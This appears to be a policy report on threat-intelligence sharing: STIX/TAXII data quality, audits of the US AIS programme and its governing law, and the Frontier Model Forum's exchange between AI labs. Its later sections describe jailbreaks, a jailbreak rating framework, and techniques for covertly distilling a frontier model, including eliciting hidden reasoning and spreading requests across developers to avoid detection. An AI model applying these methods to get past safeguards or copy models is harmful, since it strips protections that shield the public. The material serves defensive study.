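3. The server checks that firm B has access and returns the matching objects, oldest first.
4. Firm B's software adds the address to the firewall's blocklist. This step is outside TAXII, and firm B decides how to do it.

"Added" here refers to when the server received the object. If firm A found the address in January and posted it in June, firm B's software would receive it in June as a new item. TAXII speeds up only delivery, and the long delays that Griffioen and colleagues measured came mostly before it.

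OASIS leaves each community to decide who gets access. It plans to add "channels" that would push new objects to subscribers immediately, but TAXII 2.1 only reserves the name.

### MISP and the Traffic Light Protocol

Many groups exchange indicators through MISP, an open-source platform with its own format. According to the MISP project, Christophe Vandeplas began it around May 2011 because he was receiving too many indicators in emails and PDFs that machines couldn't read. His employer, the Belgian military, adopted it that August, and NATO later hired a developer to extend it.

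Even though good software exists, security experts at large Finnish organisations in energy, healthcare and transport told Henttonen and Rajamaki in interviews that people still shared much of their threat intelligence by email and chat.

Whatever the channel, senders need a way to limit who sees the information. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from an international association of incident response teams, provides four labels:

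| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know, in the recipient's organisation and among its clients |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

TLP:AMBER+STRICT, a stricter version of amber, rules out sharing with clients. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows has to ask the source.

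Nothing technical enforces the labels. FIRST designed them mainly for sharing between people, and leaves their use in automated exchanges to whoever builds the exchange. STIX can attach a label to a whole object or to one field, so firm A could mark the address green and the description of its own breach amber. Firm B's software can read the amber label, but it can't easily tell which of firm B's clients need to know.

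Who can receive information labeled green also depends on how the sender defines the community, which by default is everyone in cybersecurity. If an AI developer labeled the details of a model failure green without specifying that it meant only other developers, it would permit much wider circulation than it intended.

### What ten public sources contained

In *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (2024), Jin, Kim and colleagues studied how organisations use STIX. They collected every object they could get from ten public sources between October 2014 and April 2023, a total of 10.4 million, and had about 6.4 million left after removing duplicates.

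About 61% of the remaining objects were in STIX 1, which nested objects inside one another and let producers describe the same threat in several ways. STIX 2, from 2017, is flatter and easier to process. A TAXII server can't offer both versions, so when an exchange upgrades, its members have to upgrade too. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme also had this problem.

Three services, AlienVault, Hail a TAXII and IBM, supplied 87% of everything collected, so the results largely describe the habits of those three.

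Of the objects collected, 37.89% repeated something the same provider had already published, which makes the sources look more productive than they are. Only 4.10% duplicated another provider's data, consistent with the low overlap between feeds. Some repeats may contain new information, such as when an address that attacked in January attacks again in June, but STIX has sightings for reporting this, and the producers hardly used them.

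Together, the ten sources published an average of 2,063 unique objects a day. Jin and colleagues consider this far too few, because the testing institute AV-TEST registers over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs every day. Public STIX data surely misses most threats, but this comparison is weak evidence of that. The average covers more than eight years, including the early ones when few organisations used STIX, and one object can describe a malware family with thousands of variants.

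Indicators made up 99% of the STIX 1 objects and 95% of the STIX 2 objects. Jin and colleagues state in their abstract that malware hashes and web addresses make up more than 90% of the data, but that seems to be the figure for indicators of all kinds. They checked a sample of 672,985 indicators from 2020 to 2022 in detail and found that 69% were hashes and web addresses, and the rest were domains and IP addresses.

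Very few indicators came with a chain like the one from 203.0.113.7 to Paper Heron. The STIX 2 data contained 2.34 million indicators but only 47,666 relationships, 2,733 malware objects, 1,273 sightings and 723 attackers. Even if every relationship had involved a different indicator, about 98% of the indicators would have had none. The data also contained 57,165 reports, which can group indicators without relationships, so some of the other indicators may have had context from a report.

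### Fields that producers leave empty

The table shows how often producers filled in some of the fields in STIX 2 indicators.

| Field | What the recipient learns | Compulsory | Filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | What to look for | Yes | 100% |
| Valid from | When it became valid | Yes | 100% |
| Name | What the producer calls it | No | Nearly 100% |
| Description | Anything, as free text | No | 93% |
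| Kill chain phases | Which stage of an attack it belongs to | No | 17% |
| Created by | Who produced the record | No | 10% |
| Valid until | When to stop using it | No | 1.4% |

Nearly all producers gave a name and most wrote a description, though both fields are optional. They skipped the optional fields that need a specific answer. They skipped the expiry date most often, although recipients who block addresses automatically badly need it.

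Only 0.09% of the STIX 1 indicators had a detection rule, which can describe suspicious network traffic in more detail than an address or hash does. This is less serious than it sounds, because 99.92% of the indicators included the address, hash or other trace itself, and a firewall can block an address without a rule. The figure doesn't apply to STIX 2, where every indicator must have a pattern, though the pattern may be as simple as one address.

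In both versions, 19% of the attacker entries had the name of a piece of malware or a technique in the field for the attacker's name. There were only about 1,440 attacker entries, so around 270 were wrong. A person would often notice the mistake, but a program that counts attacks by group would add a group that doesn't exist.

More than half of the indicators had narrative text containing information that belonged in a dedicated field. In one of the paper's examples, a record's title and description mention the malware ATMDtrack and the North Korean group Lazarus, but the record has no malware or attacker object. A program that searches attacker objects for Lazarus won't find it. In 98% of the STIX 2 indicators, the method of attack appeared only in the description.

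Jin and colleagues found these cases by searching descriptions for keywords, which was accurate for 87% of the 100 descriptions they checked by hand. An analyst can still get context from a narrative description, but has to find the time to read it.

### Quick with web addresses, slow with malware

About 72% of the web addresses appeared in STIX no later than the day they appeared on VirusTotal. The figure was 88% for Hybrid Analysis, a similar scanning service. This is a good result because many malicious sites last only a day or so.

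This result may mostly reflect PhishTank, however. That volunteer project supplied 87% of the web addresses in the detailed sample, and the comparison with VirusTotal covered almost the same number of addresses. We can't tell from it whether other producers are as quick.

File hashes usually appeared in STIX data well after they reached VirusTotal. Jin and colleagues examined two famous pieces of malware: Mirai, which turns household devices into a botnet, and WannaCry, which locks files and demands a ransom. Only AlienVault and IBM had the hash of the first known sample of either. They published the Mirai hash 55 and 43 days after VirusTotal received the file, and the WannaCry hash 96 and 109 days after. Hashes of later variants took 10 to 50 days on average to appear.

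The first samples may exaggerate the problem because their delay starts when somebody uploaded the file, possibly long before anyone realised that it mattered. *From Text to Actionable Intelligence* (2025) repeats the range of 43 to 109 days as the delay for threat objects other than web addresses, but that range comes from two files at two providers.

### Shared syntax, separate meanings

STIX standardises syntax, the layout of a record. Software can check that an indicator has its eight fields and that the expiry date comes after the start date. It can't check whether a name in the attacker field belongs to an attacker, because the group name "Lazarus" and the malware name "ATMDtrack" are both valid text. Recipients also need shared meaning, which requires producers to use the same field for the same kind of fact and the same word for the same thing.

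Requiring more fields would help only if producers knew what to put in them. A sensor records the address and time of an attack, but not who was behind it or when the address will pass to somebody else. If OASIS required an expiry date, the sensor's operator would probably enter the same arbitrary period for every address. Similarly, software that converts an existing blocklist into STIX can't add context that the list never contained.

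Producers also have to fill in the fields, while recipients get most of the benefit. Jin and colleagues cite a research project in which three full-time annotators took five months to label 133 threat reports, or more than two person-days per report. A firm wouldn't need to be that thorough, but it might still paste in a paragraph instead of filling in the fields. *From Text to Actionable Intelligence* is one of several attempts to have software turn such paragraphs into STIX objects and relationships. Language models should make this much less work, which would help with information that the sender put in the wrong place but not with information that the sender left out.

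Producers also struggle to agree on terms. OASIS suggests standard terms for many fields so that one producer doesn't write "Energy" and another "Energy Sector", but it lets producers use their own where none fits, and many do. Only two of STIX 1's 18 standard terms for types of malware appeared in the data. About 60% of the malware names matched nothing in a reference list of over 4,000 families, mostly because producers followed their own naming habits, and sometimes because they misspelled a name, as in "Wancry".

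A closed list would end the variation but cause other errors. OASIS added "legal" to its suggested industries only in the April 2025 revision, almost four years after version 2.1. With a closed list, anyone who reported an attack on a law firm before then would have had to choose the wrong industry or leave the field blank. AI systems and their failures change faster than the list of industries does, so a fixed list of AI failure types would probably become outdated sooner.

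A correctly completed field may still not match other sources. Jin and colleagues compared indicators with 4,042 reports from security companies. The named attacker matched the reports for 90% of the indicators in STIX 1 but only 46% in STIX 2, and the named malware matched for just 5% in STIX 2. Some of the mismatches may be different names for the same attacker or malware, the problem that Bouwman and colleagues had with their two vendors.

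MITRE's ATT&CK, a carefully edited public catalogue of attackers' techniques, is available in STIX and is much richer than a list of addresses, but it still has gaps. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (2025) tested how far software could use ATT&CK's main collection to re-enact attacks, and concluded that the public data lacks some of the procedural detail needed to run them directly.

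*Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) attributes the patchy adoption of STIX to the complexity of the specification, and Jin and colleagues suggest that it may also explain the unused fields, but neither tested this. The sources also used different objects and fields for the same data, probably because each had its own web form with its own options and defaults, which would be easier to change than the specification. If the forms are the cause, an AI exchange may get better reports by asking for the model version on its form than by defining a field for it in a standard.

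Jin and colleagues also recommend that producers identify themselves, because VirusTotal confirmed 99.8% of the web addresses with a named producer and 78% of those without. But every address with a named producer came from PhishTank, so the comparison shows that PhishTank is accurate but can't show that identifying themselves makes producers more careful.

### Private exchanges may differ

Jin and colleagues started with 84 services connected to STIX. They couldn't reach 23 of them, another 32 used STIX without publishing any, and 19 were closed or required payment. The remaining ten were all public, so the study can't show how members of a private exchange fill in their records.

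Private records could well be better than public ones. If Paine et al. are right about self-censorship, it should be worst in public sources, which have the largest and least trusted audience. A closed exchange can also agree on its own vocabulary, reject incomplete records and ask a member what an entry means. But its members have no more spare time than anyone else, and belonging to a private group doesn't increase what their sensors can detect about an attacker.

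The paper's subtitle is a question about whether sharing really helps, but the study didn't track what recipients did with the data. It would rate a complete record that nobody opened above a bare hash that stopped an attack.

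## The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a large cyber threat intelligence exchange that the US government has offered free since March 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps organisations defend their networks, runs it. Auditors have asked AIS members whether the data they receive is useful.

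The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has audited CISA's sharing five times. According to the audits, the programme circulated around ten million indicators in some years, most of them from one member, and recipients often couldn't tell what to do with them.

### What the 2015 Act allows

AIS exists because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which became law on December 18, 2015, required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a way for companies and other outsiders to send threat information to the government. They had no readily available method before, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a short assessment by Congress's audit office.

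The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines the findings of several inspectors general, summarises the Act's main provisions. Sharing is voluntary, and a private organisation that follows the Act's procedures is protected from liability for what it shares. Before sharing, it must remove any personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. The protection also covers sharing between companies, so it matters to groups that don't take part in AIS.

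In the fake invoice case, firm A could share the address the email came from, because it is part of the attack, but would have to leave out the name of the employee who opened the attachment. The government may use what it receives only for defending networks and for limited law enforcement purposes, according to CISA (2023).

The Act defines a cybersecurity threat, roughly, as an action that may lead to unauthorised harm to a computer system or its data. It would probably protect an AI developer that shared the addresses of servers used in an AI-assisted break-in. It probably wouldn't protect a developer that reported someone for writing romance scams with a chatbot, because the scammer isn't attacking a computer. It is less clear how the Act would treat a report about an AI agent that deleted customer records by mistake.

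### From firm A to firm B through CISA

AIS carries STIX records over TAXII, with CISA's server in the middle, as CISA's *How Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Works* explains. Suppose firm A wants to warn others about the server at 203.0.113.7:

1. Firm A agrees to the terms of use, obtains a digital certificate to prove its identity and sets up TAXII software, the steps CISA lists for new members. The software sends the record to CISA's server.
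2. CISA's system checks the format and looks for possible personal information. If it finds any, an analyst reviews the record and removes whatever isn't directly related to the threat. Since an upgrade in 2022, firm A can see whether its record has passed or is waiting for review, according to CISA.
3. CISA removes firm A's name, unless firm A has agreed to let others see it.
4. CISA adds an "opinion score", which reflects whether it can corroborate the record from other sources.
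5. The record goes into one or more of three collections. One is for all participants, one is for federal agencies, and one is for companies that have signed a closer cooperation agreement with CISA. Firm B's software downloads the record and decides what to do with it.

Some of these steps protect the contributor but disadvantage the recipient. Removing firm A's name hides its breach from customers and competitors, but firm B then can't judge the source's reliability or ask it questions.

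The opinion score, like the pandemic coalition's VirusTotal check, counts against threats that only one organisation has seen, so a firewall that ignores low-scoring records may miss the newest threats. AIS handles this better than the coalition did, because it still shares each record, along with its score, and lets recipients choose their own thresholds.

Some indicators came from secret sources, and analysts removed the classified parts before putting those indicators into AIS. In 2017 and 2018 they did this by email and by hand. The background often stayed classified, so a recipient could get an address that a government agency had good reason to think was malicious without being told why.

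### Few contributors, and sometimes one

Most AIS members only receive indicators. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that 2 of 188 participants (about 1%) shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 (about 4%) did in 2018. In the pandemic coalition's AlienVault group, the share was 6%.

These shares may understate how many organisations' findings reached AIS, because a participant can be an information sharing centre or a security company that passes on what its members or customers have seen. The auditors still considered the shortage of contributors the main obstacle to better information.

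DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives yearly counts of indicators from 2017 on. These counts include defensive measures, such as techniques for detecting or blocking an attack.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | All participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | nearly 0.2 million |
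| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators had little relation to the number of participants. Half of the participants left between 2020 and 2021, while the number of indicators fell by less than a fifth. The next year, AIS lost only 15 more participants, but the number of indicators fell by 92%.

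Most of that drop came from a single federal agency, which the inspector general's 2024 audit didn't name. The agency had shared about 9 million indicators and then stopped. The federal collection shrank by 99%. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, a news account of the audit, reports that the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system to AIS.

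The recovery in 2024 also depended on one member. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March and added more than 4 million indicators to both the public and the federal collection. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the total for 2024 would have been about 1.5 million:

4,955,678 × 11% + 5,319,753 × 17% + 6,151 ≈ 1.5 million

That would still have been an increase of roughly 40% on 2023, but the published figures show an almost tenfold increase. If the federal agency's 9 million indicators all date from 2021, the other members supplied about 0.9 million that year. So they may have contributed a fairly steady amount of about 1 million a year while the total varied between 0.8 million and 10 million.

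The platform passes on data from its own customers, so its indicators may reflect attacks on many different organisations, and the 2024 collection may be less narrow than the 89% suggests. AIS is still vulnerable, because one company can withdraw all of that data at once. A new AI exchange could easily end up in the same position if one large developer has far more users, and more investigators, than the other members.

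The table's participant numbers leave out the many organisations that receive AIS data through a sharing centre, a commercial product or a service that CISA runs for other agencies. The number of participants has fallen by 65% since 2020, but the number of networks that use AIS could have fallen by much less, or even risen.

### Counts that nobody could verify

DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that neither the auditors nor CISA could trace the totals for 2019 and 2020 back to the databases.

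CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases. They had once used a dashboard to produce such counts, but CISA shut it down in 2018 because of a staff shortage. By the time of the audit, staff had to ask a contractor to query the system. The documents the auditors received were incomplete and contradictory. One diagram showed data flowing into the archive and back out, while another showed it only flowing in. Officials also said AIS had no way to confirm how many distinct indicators it had shared.

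The auditors recommended a formal process for checking the numbers. CISA agreed and cited its new opinion score as the solution. The auditors rejected this answer because the score rates individual indicators and has nothing to do with counting them.

Even when CISA's figures add up correctly, they count many indicators more than once. The 2024 total is the sum of the three collections:

4,955,678 (public) + 5,319,753 (federal) + 6,151 (closer partners) = 10,281,582

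The official total counts an indicator twice if it appears in two collections. CISA officials said federal participants had access to everything in all three collections, so the federal collection may include nearly all of the other two. If it does, AIS shared about 5.3 million different indicators in 2024, roughly half the official total.

The earliest totals are also less exact than they look. The 2020 audit counted 332,389 indicators shared with private organisations in 2017 and a rounded 1.4 million shared with federal agencies, which already included the first figure. The 2025 audit gives the 2017 total as 1,732,389, the sum of the two. Its 2018 total is the sum of 407,831 and a rounded 4 million.

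Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of success. In the programme's early days, an official told The CyberWire, a security news service, that AIS was about "volume and velocity". The inspector general's first audit, in November 2017, criticised this emphasis because the system didn't give recipients the quality or context they needed. AIS volume peaked in 2020, but the participants whom auditors interviewed about that period generally said the information wasn't consistently useful.

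The auditors themselves still rely partly on volume. Their 2025 report concludes that CISA had improved its ability to share threats in real time because it was sharing more indicators, although a few pages earlier it attributes the increase mainly to one company. An agency that runs one of the new federal channels for AI incidents will probably be just as tempted to publish the number of reports received, since that number is easy to produce and usually rises. It would be more informative to publish how many members contributed and how many reports led a recipient to change something.

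### What recipients thought of the data

The 2020 audit gathered opinions from 17 participants, ten of them federal agencies and seven of them private companies.

| Main opinion | Federal agencies | Private companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators lacked context | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| AIS was effective or helpful | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No opinion | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Six of the 17 said they had to add information from other sources before they could use the indicators. Some reported false positives. But opinion was less divided than the table suggests, because some of those who thought the indicators weren't very accurate still found them beneficial.

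The auditors used "context" loosely, giving IP addresses, domain names and file hashes as examples, although these are the indicators themselves. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies was more precise in a 2021 report, which the 2022 audit cites, finding that much of the information from AIS came without any explanation of why an indicator was bad or whether it was still relevant. Jin and colleagues found the same gaps in public STIX data.

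For the 2022 audit, the auditors interviewed eight participants and heard similar complaints, along with reports of specific mistakes. Some members had shared unconfirmed reports of malware, which set off false alarms in other members' security tools. Private companies' customers got alerts about items in the public collection that turned out to be "known good", or already established as harmless. Large agencies could filter out doubtful indicators, but smaller recipients often lacked the tools or expertise to do so.

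CISA responded by improving its allow list, a list of harmless items that AIS should never distribute. The list can prevent only mistakes that somebody has already noticed, so it won't include an attacker's old address that a harmless business has just taken over.

The 2025 audit is more positive, but its findings are based on little evidence. The auditors asked 135 participants for feedback and only 10 replied, all of them private organisations. None of the 25 federal agencies did. The participants they interviewed found AIS useful and effective, but people who like a service, or at least still use it, are more likely to answer questions about it. Only 105 organisations were connected in 2024, so some of those that didn't reply had presumably left.

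The Justice Department feeds AIS indicators into a commercial tool, which it has used to write many detection rules, according to the Intelligence Community OIG. The Energy Department's software automatically downloads threat information and redistributes it across the department. But the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence didn't use AIS to receive indicators in 2023 and 2024. In May 2024 the Treasury started its own feed for financial institutions, with sources chosen for that industry.

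The Treasury's decision fits what recipients have told CISA. They object less to the volume than to the difficulty of finding indicators relevant to their industry. Some of their security devices can hold only a limited number of indicators, so they have to guess which ones to load from an uncategorised list of millions. Some recipients prefer not to load any of it.

Other official reviews are more favourable. GAO concluded that the policies adopted under the Act had helped information sharing, and the inspectors general's joint report found that sharing had improved over 2023 and 2024. These reviews mostly checked whether agencies had followed the Act, for example by writing procedures, removing personal information and sharing promptly. An agency can meet these requirements and still share indicators that nobody uses. The homeland security auditors checked 17 unclassified indicators from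 each year for timeliness and adequacy, and found no problems.

### Why members don't contribute

The audits give several reasons for the lack of contributors, most of them to do with effort rather than law. Small agencies and companies don't have the staff to prepare indicators. They can describe an attack in an email, but find it too hard to turn the email into a valid STIX record. CISA officials said in the 2025 audit that many commercial security products still couldn't produce records in the format AIS requires, and that few federal agencies used the more specialised software that could.

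Participants asked for training in how to use the indicators and how to send their own, but CISA had little help to offer. It had no dedicated staff for AIS in 2017 or 2018, and the programme manager spent half of her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. In August 2021 the programme lost two contractor positions when funding ran out.

Some members were reluctant to share for other reasons. A few federal agencies were willing to share with American companies but not with the foreign members who also receive the public collection. Some members would share only within their own industry, but AIS has no collections for single industries. Others thought the wider community already had anything they could offer. The low overlap between feeds suggests they were wrong, but doesn't prove it.

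AIS also gives members no particular reason to contribute. A company that sends nothing receives the same public collection as one that sends thousands of indicators, and it avoids the work of sending them.

The Act's legal protection was in force throughout, yet only two participants contributed in 2017, so legal protection isn't enough to make an exchange work. It may still matter, because the Act also protects companies that share with each other directly or through a sharing centre. They may have shared much more that way, and contributions to AIS don't measure it. AI developers often name liability as an obstacle, and the AIS figures suggest that a similar law would remove that obstacle but not reduce the work of preparing reports.

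The missing context has some of the same causes. AIS originally had few fields for context, and some of those were restricted or optional. CISA expected to fix this with AIS 2.0 by the end of 2018, but it was waiting for OASIS to finish the new STIX and TAXII standards and didn't launch the upgrade until March 2022. It switched off the old version in May 2023, the same year the number of participants reached its low of 88. Some members may have left because they couldn't or wouldn't replace their software, although the auditors don't draw that connection.

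The auditors blame the loss of members largely on poor outreach. According to The Record, CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting AIS without explaining why. One major organisation found out about the programme only through its own research. CISA had planned an online marketplace to advertise AIS, but never launched it after a reorganisation. Weak outreach may explain why few new members joined, but the 2022 pause in promotion can't explain most of the decline, because participation had already fallen from 304 to 150 by 2021.

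CISA has agreed with the auditors' recommendations every time. It wrote a submission guide, completed the upgrade and added contractors. In September 2024 it began work on a strategy called Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services, under which it is supposed to recruit specific groups of contributors, measure the quality of what they share and eventually fold AIS into a larger platform. The 2025 audit still found too little outreach and too much reliance on one member.

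### A programme without a settled future

CISA couldn't tell the auditors in 2024 what AIS had cost because it hadn't tracked the spending separately. A year later it put the average operating cost at $1 million a month. That is about $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024, close to what the bank interviewed by Bouwman and colleagues paid for one commercial feed. The cost per recipient is lower because many organisations get the data indirectly.

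In September 2025 the auditors recommended that CISA decide whether AIS was worth keeping. CISA replied that it had no near-term plans to end it, even if the Act expired, and that it would finish evaluating the costs and benefits by June 30, 2026. It doesn't seem to have published the result. In October 2026 the agency set out a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities as it rebuilds after staffing cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). It is unclear whether CISA will keep AIS after that review.

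The Act's future has been in doubt for over a year. It was written to last ten years, until September 30, 2025, and briefly expired during the government shutdown that followed (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Congress then revived it until January 30, 2026. Another extension ran to the end of September. A stopgap funding bill then extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). By November 2026, the Act had lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*).

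As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire within days. The House version of the annual defence bill, unlike the Senate version, would extend it for ten years. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups have asked Congress to adopt the House version. The groups argue that AI lets attackers find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have no time to hesitate over legal questions.

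Few people in this dispute object to the Act's rules on sharing. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, is the main opponent of a long extension. He wants any such extension to include limits on the agency CISA because he believes its past work on disinformation threatened free speech. The Trump administration says that work was wrong but has ended, and its cyber officials want the Act renewed without changes. The Biden administration denied that the work had restricted speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) described the two sides as deadlocked in October.

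A lapse in the Act removes protection only for new sharing, so companies remain protected for what they shared while it was in force. CISA told its auditors that expiry would probably reduce the number of indicators shared, and industry groups have warned of the same thing. Yearly totals are too coarse to show whether the two lapses had this effect, especially when a single member can change them by millions.

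## How AI labs exchange intelligence on misuse

Any organisation that accepts the terms can join AIS. The largest American AI developers use a much smaller and more private exchange, run by the Frontier Model Forum. It has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three conditions for membership: the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models (the most advanced ones) at scale, a track record of safety, and a clear intention to contribute. AIS has no equivalent of the last condition, though that condition doesn't oblige Forum members to supply reports. The Forum took in $3 million for all its work in its 2025 financial year, about a quarter of what AIS costs to run.

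### What the members agreed to share

All the members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining its scope and the legal protections it needed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, a standing description of the exchange, gives three categories of information:

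| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, cyber indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, acting autonomously |

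A jailbreak is a reproducible technique for getting past the safeguards that restrict what a model will do.

The definition of "threats" is about attacks on models, and much misuse involves no such attack. A jailbreak that a hacker uses to make a model write malware counts as a vulnerability, but writing romance scams with a chatbot, without any trick, doesn't seem to fit any of the three categories. The Forum also limits the agreement to serious risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The agreement therefore doesn't appear to cover ordinary fraud, though members may warn each other about it in other ways.

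The Frontier Model Forum deliberately keeps the scope narrow because it wants to connect the teams that build defences against a particular risk. It warns that a vague mandate can overwhelm them with information that lacks context or is irrelevant to their decisions. The Forum's executive director also asks for meaningful information over volume in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). AIS initially gave more weight to volume.

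### How a jailbreak report can be used

Suppose a researcher at one of the Forum's member companies finds a series of questions that gets the company's model to write attack code it should refuse to write. The same questions may work on other companies' models. The researcher's company can report the jailbreak as a vulnerability through the Forum's confidential channel.

Another member can then try the questions on its own model and add them to its safety tests. It can also generate similar examples to train the model to refuse, and monitor for users who ask such questions. The agreement permits nine kinds of use, including these, and each must serve safety or security. A recipient that used the material to make its model better at programming would break the agreement.

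The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce that rule. The Forum hasn't explained whether its staff check each report before it goes out, whether every member receives it, or whether recipients learn which company sent it. AIS hides the sender's identity unless the sender agrees to disclose it.

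### A first year without figures

By February 2026, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. In May it reported that the exchange had led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member firms, but didn't describe them.

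These statements come from an organisation that the industry supports, and outsiders have nothing to check them against. The Forum has not published:

- the number of reports that members have shared
- the number of members that have contributed any
- how often a report matched something another member had already seen, or led it to an attacker among its own users
- how long reports take to reach other members
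- how many reports turned out to be wrong

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list of its briefs, reports and news, contained no usage statistics for its exchange as of September 2026. Auditors used CISA's flawed counts to discover how much AIS depended on one member, but nobody outside the Forum could do the same for its exchange.

It is also unclear whether the exchange has grown. In February 2026 the Forum planned a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, notes that the Forum's members did not include SpaceXAI or any startups or smaller companies. The trial could have begun anyway, since participants wouldn't need to be members.

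In 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* gave members a common method for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. The method combines scores for how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it opens up, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

Without a common method for rating jailbreaks, one company might treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another gives it the lowest priority. The method will help only if different people rate the same jailbreak similarly. The Forum has not yet shown that they do, but it plans to test this and is taking public comments until December 21, 2026.

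### What the companies publish themselves

Developers also describe misuse in public reports. Anthropic, for example, has described GTG-20006, the espionage group that had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Meserole cites other examples from reports that Google and Anthropic published in 2025, including malware that used a general-purpose AI model to write malicious functions on demand, and relatively unskilled criminals who developed and sold AI-generated ransomware. The reports also link China, Iran, Russia and North Korea to attackers who used AI.

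These examples each describe an operation or a technique, although the developer may respond by banning particular accounts. A security team can use a description of a technique to look for similar behaviour, but to recognise the same people it needs identifying details, such as the servers they connect from. Anthropic shared intelligence on GTG-20006 with partners and may have given them more of these details than it gave the public.

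Publication dates don't show how quickly a company warned others. A company may tell its partners about an attacker long before it publishes a report, or publish without telling them first. Measuring the delay requires the date the company first noticed the activity and the date of each private warning.

Even published findings don't necessarily reach the right people at a competitor. Before its members signed their agreement, the Forum tried out briefings on work they had already published, including OpenAI's threat intelligence reports and several jailbreaks described by Anthropic. It made sure researchers at the other firms heard about this work.

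### Copying a model through its answers

In 2026, the best-documented subject of exchange between the labs is distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Developers do this legitimately to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is about outsiders who do it covertly, often in breach of the developer's terms of use. The student can gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and if the student is publicly released for download, users can remove any safeguards it does have.

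The Forum describes several ways to copy a model:

- The copier collects questions, answers and the reasoning between them as training data. Developers usually hide the full reasoning, so the copier words its prompts to draw it out.
- It submits its own chains of reasoning and asks the teacher to criticise and improve them.
- It asks the teacher to grade answers and explain every grade, which reveals how the teacher recognises errors and weighs their importance.
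- It trains a separate program to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, then adjusts the student until the program can't.

All of these can also be normal use. A company testing its customer service chatbot might ask a stronger model to grade 10,000 of the chatbot's answers and explain each grade. Someone trying to copy the stronger model could send the same requests. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to look beyond the requests, for example at whether hundreds of new accounts are sending similar ones from the same network.

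A single developer may not see enough requests to notice that someone is copying its models. If the copier splits its requests equally among three developers, each sees only a third, and the accounts at any one developer may look like unrelated customers. According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has proposed that companies share account indicators, the networks that requests come from, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts.

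Two companies can compare hashed prompts to discover that they received an identical prompt without showing each other the text, but a copier who varies the wording would avoid a match. Patterns of behaviour should be harder to disguise, but they are harder to turn into a list that another company's software can check.

### Three companies report distillation

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported distillation in February 2026, according to the dates in Meserole's notes. On February 12, Google covered it in a regular report on how attackers use AI, and OpenAI raised it in a letter to a congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic published its account on February 23, the same day as the Forum's brief.

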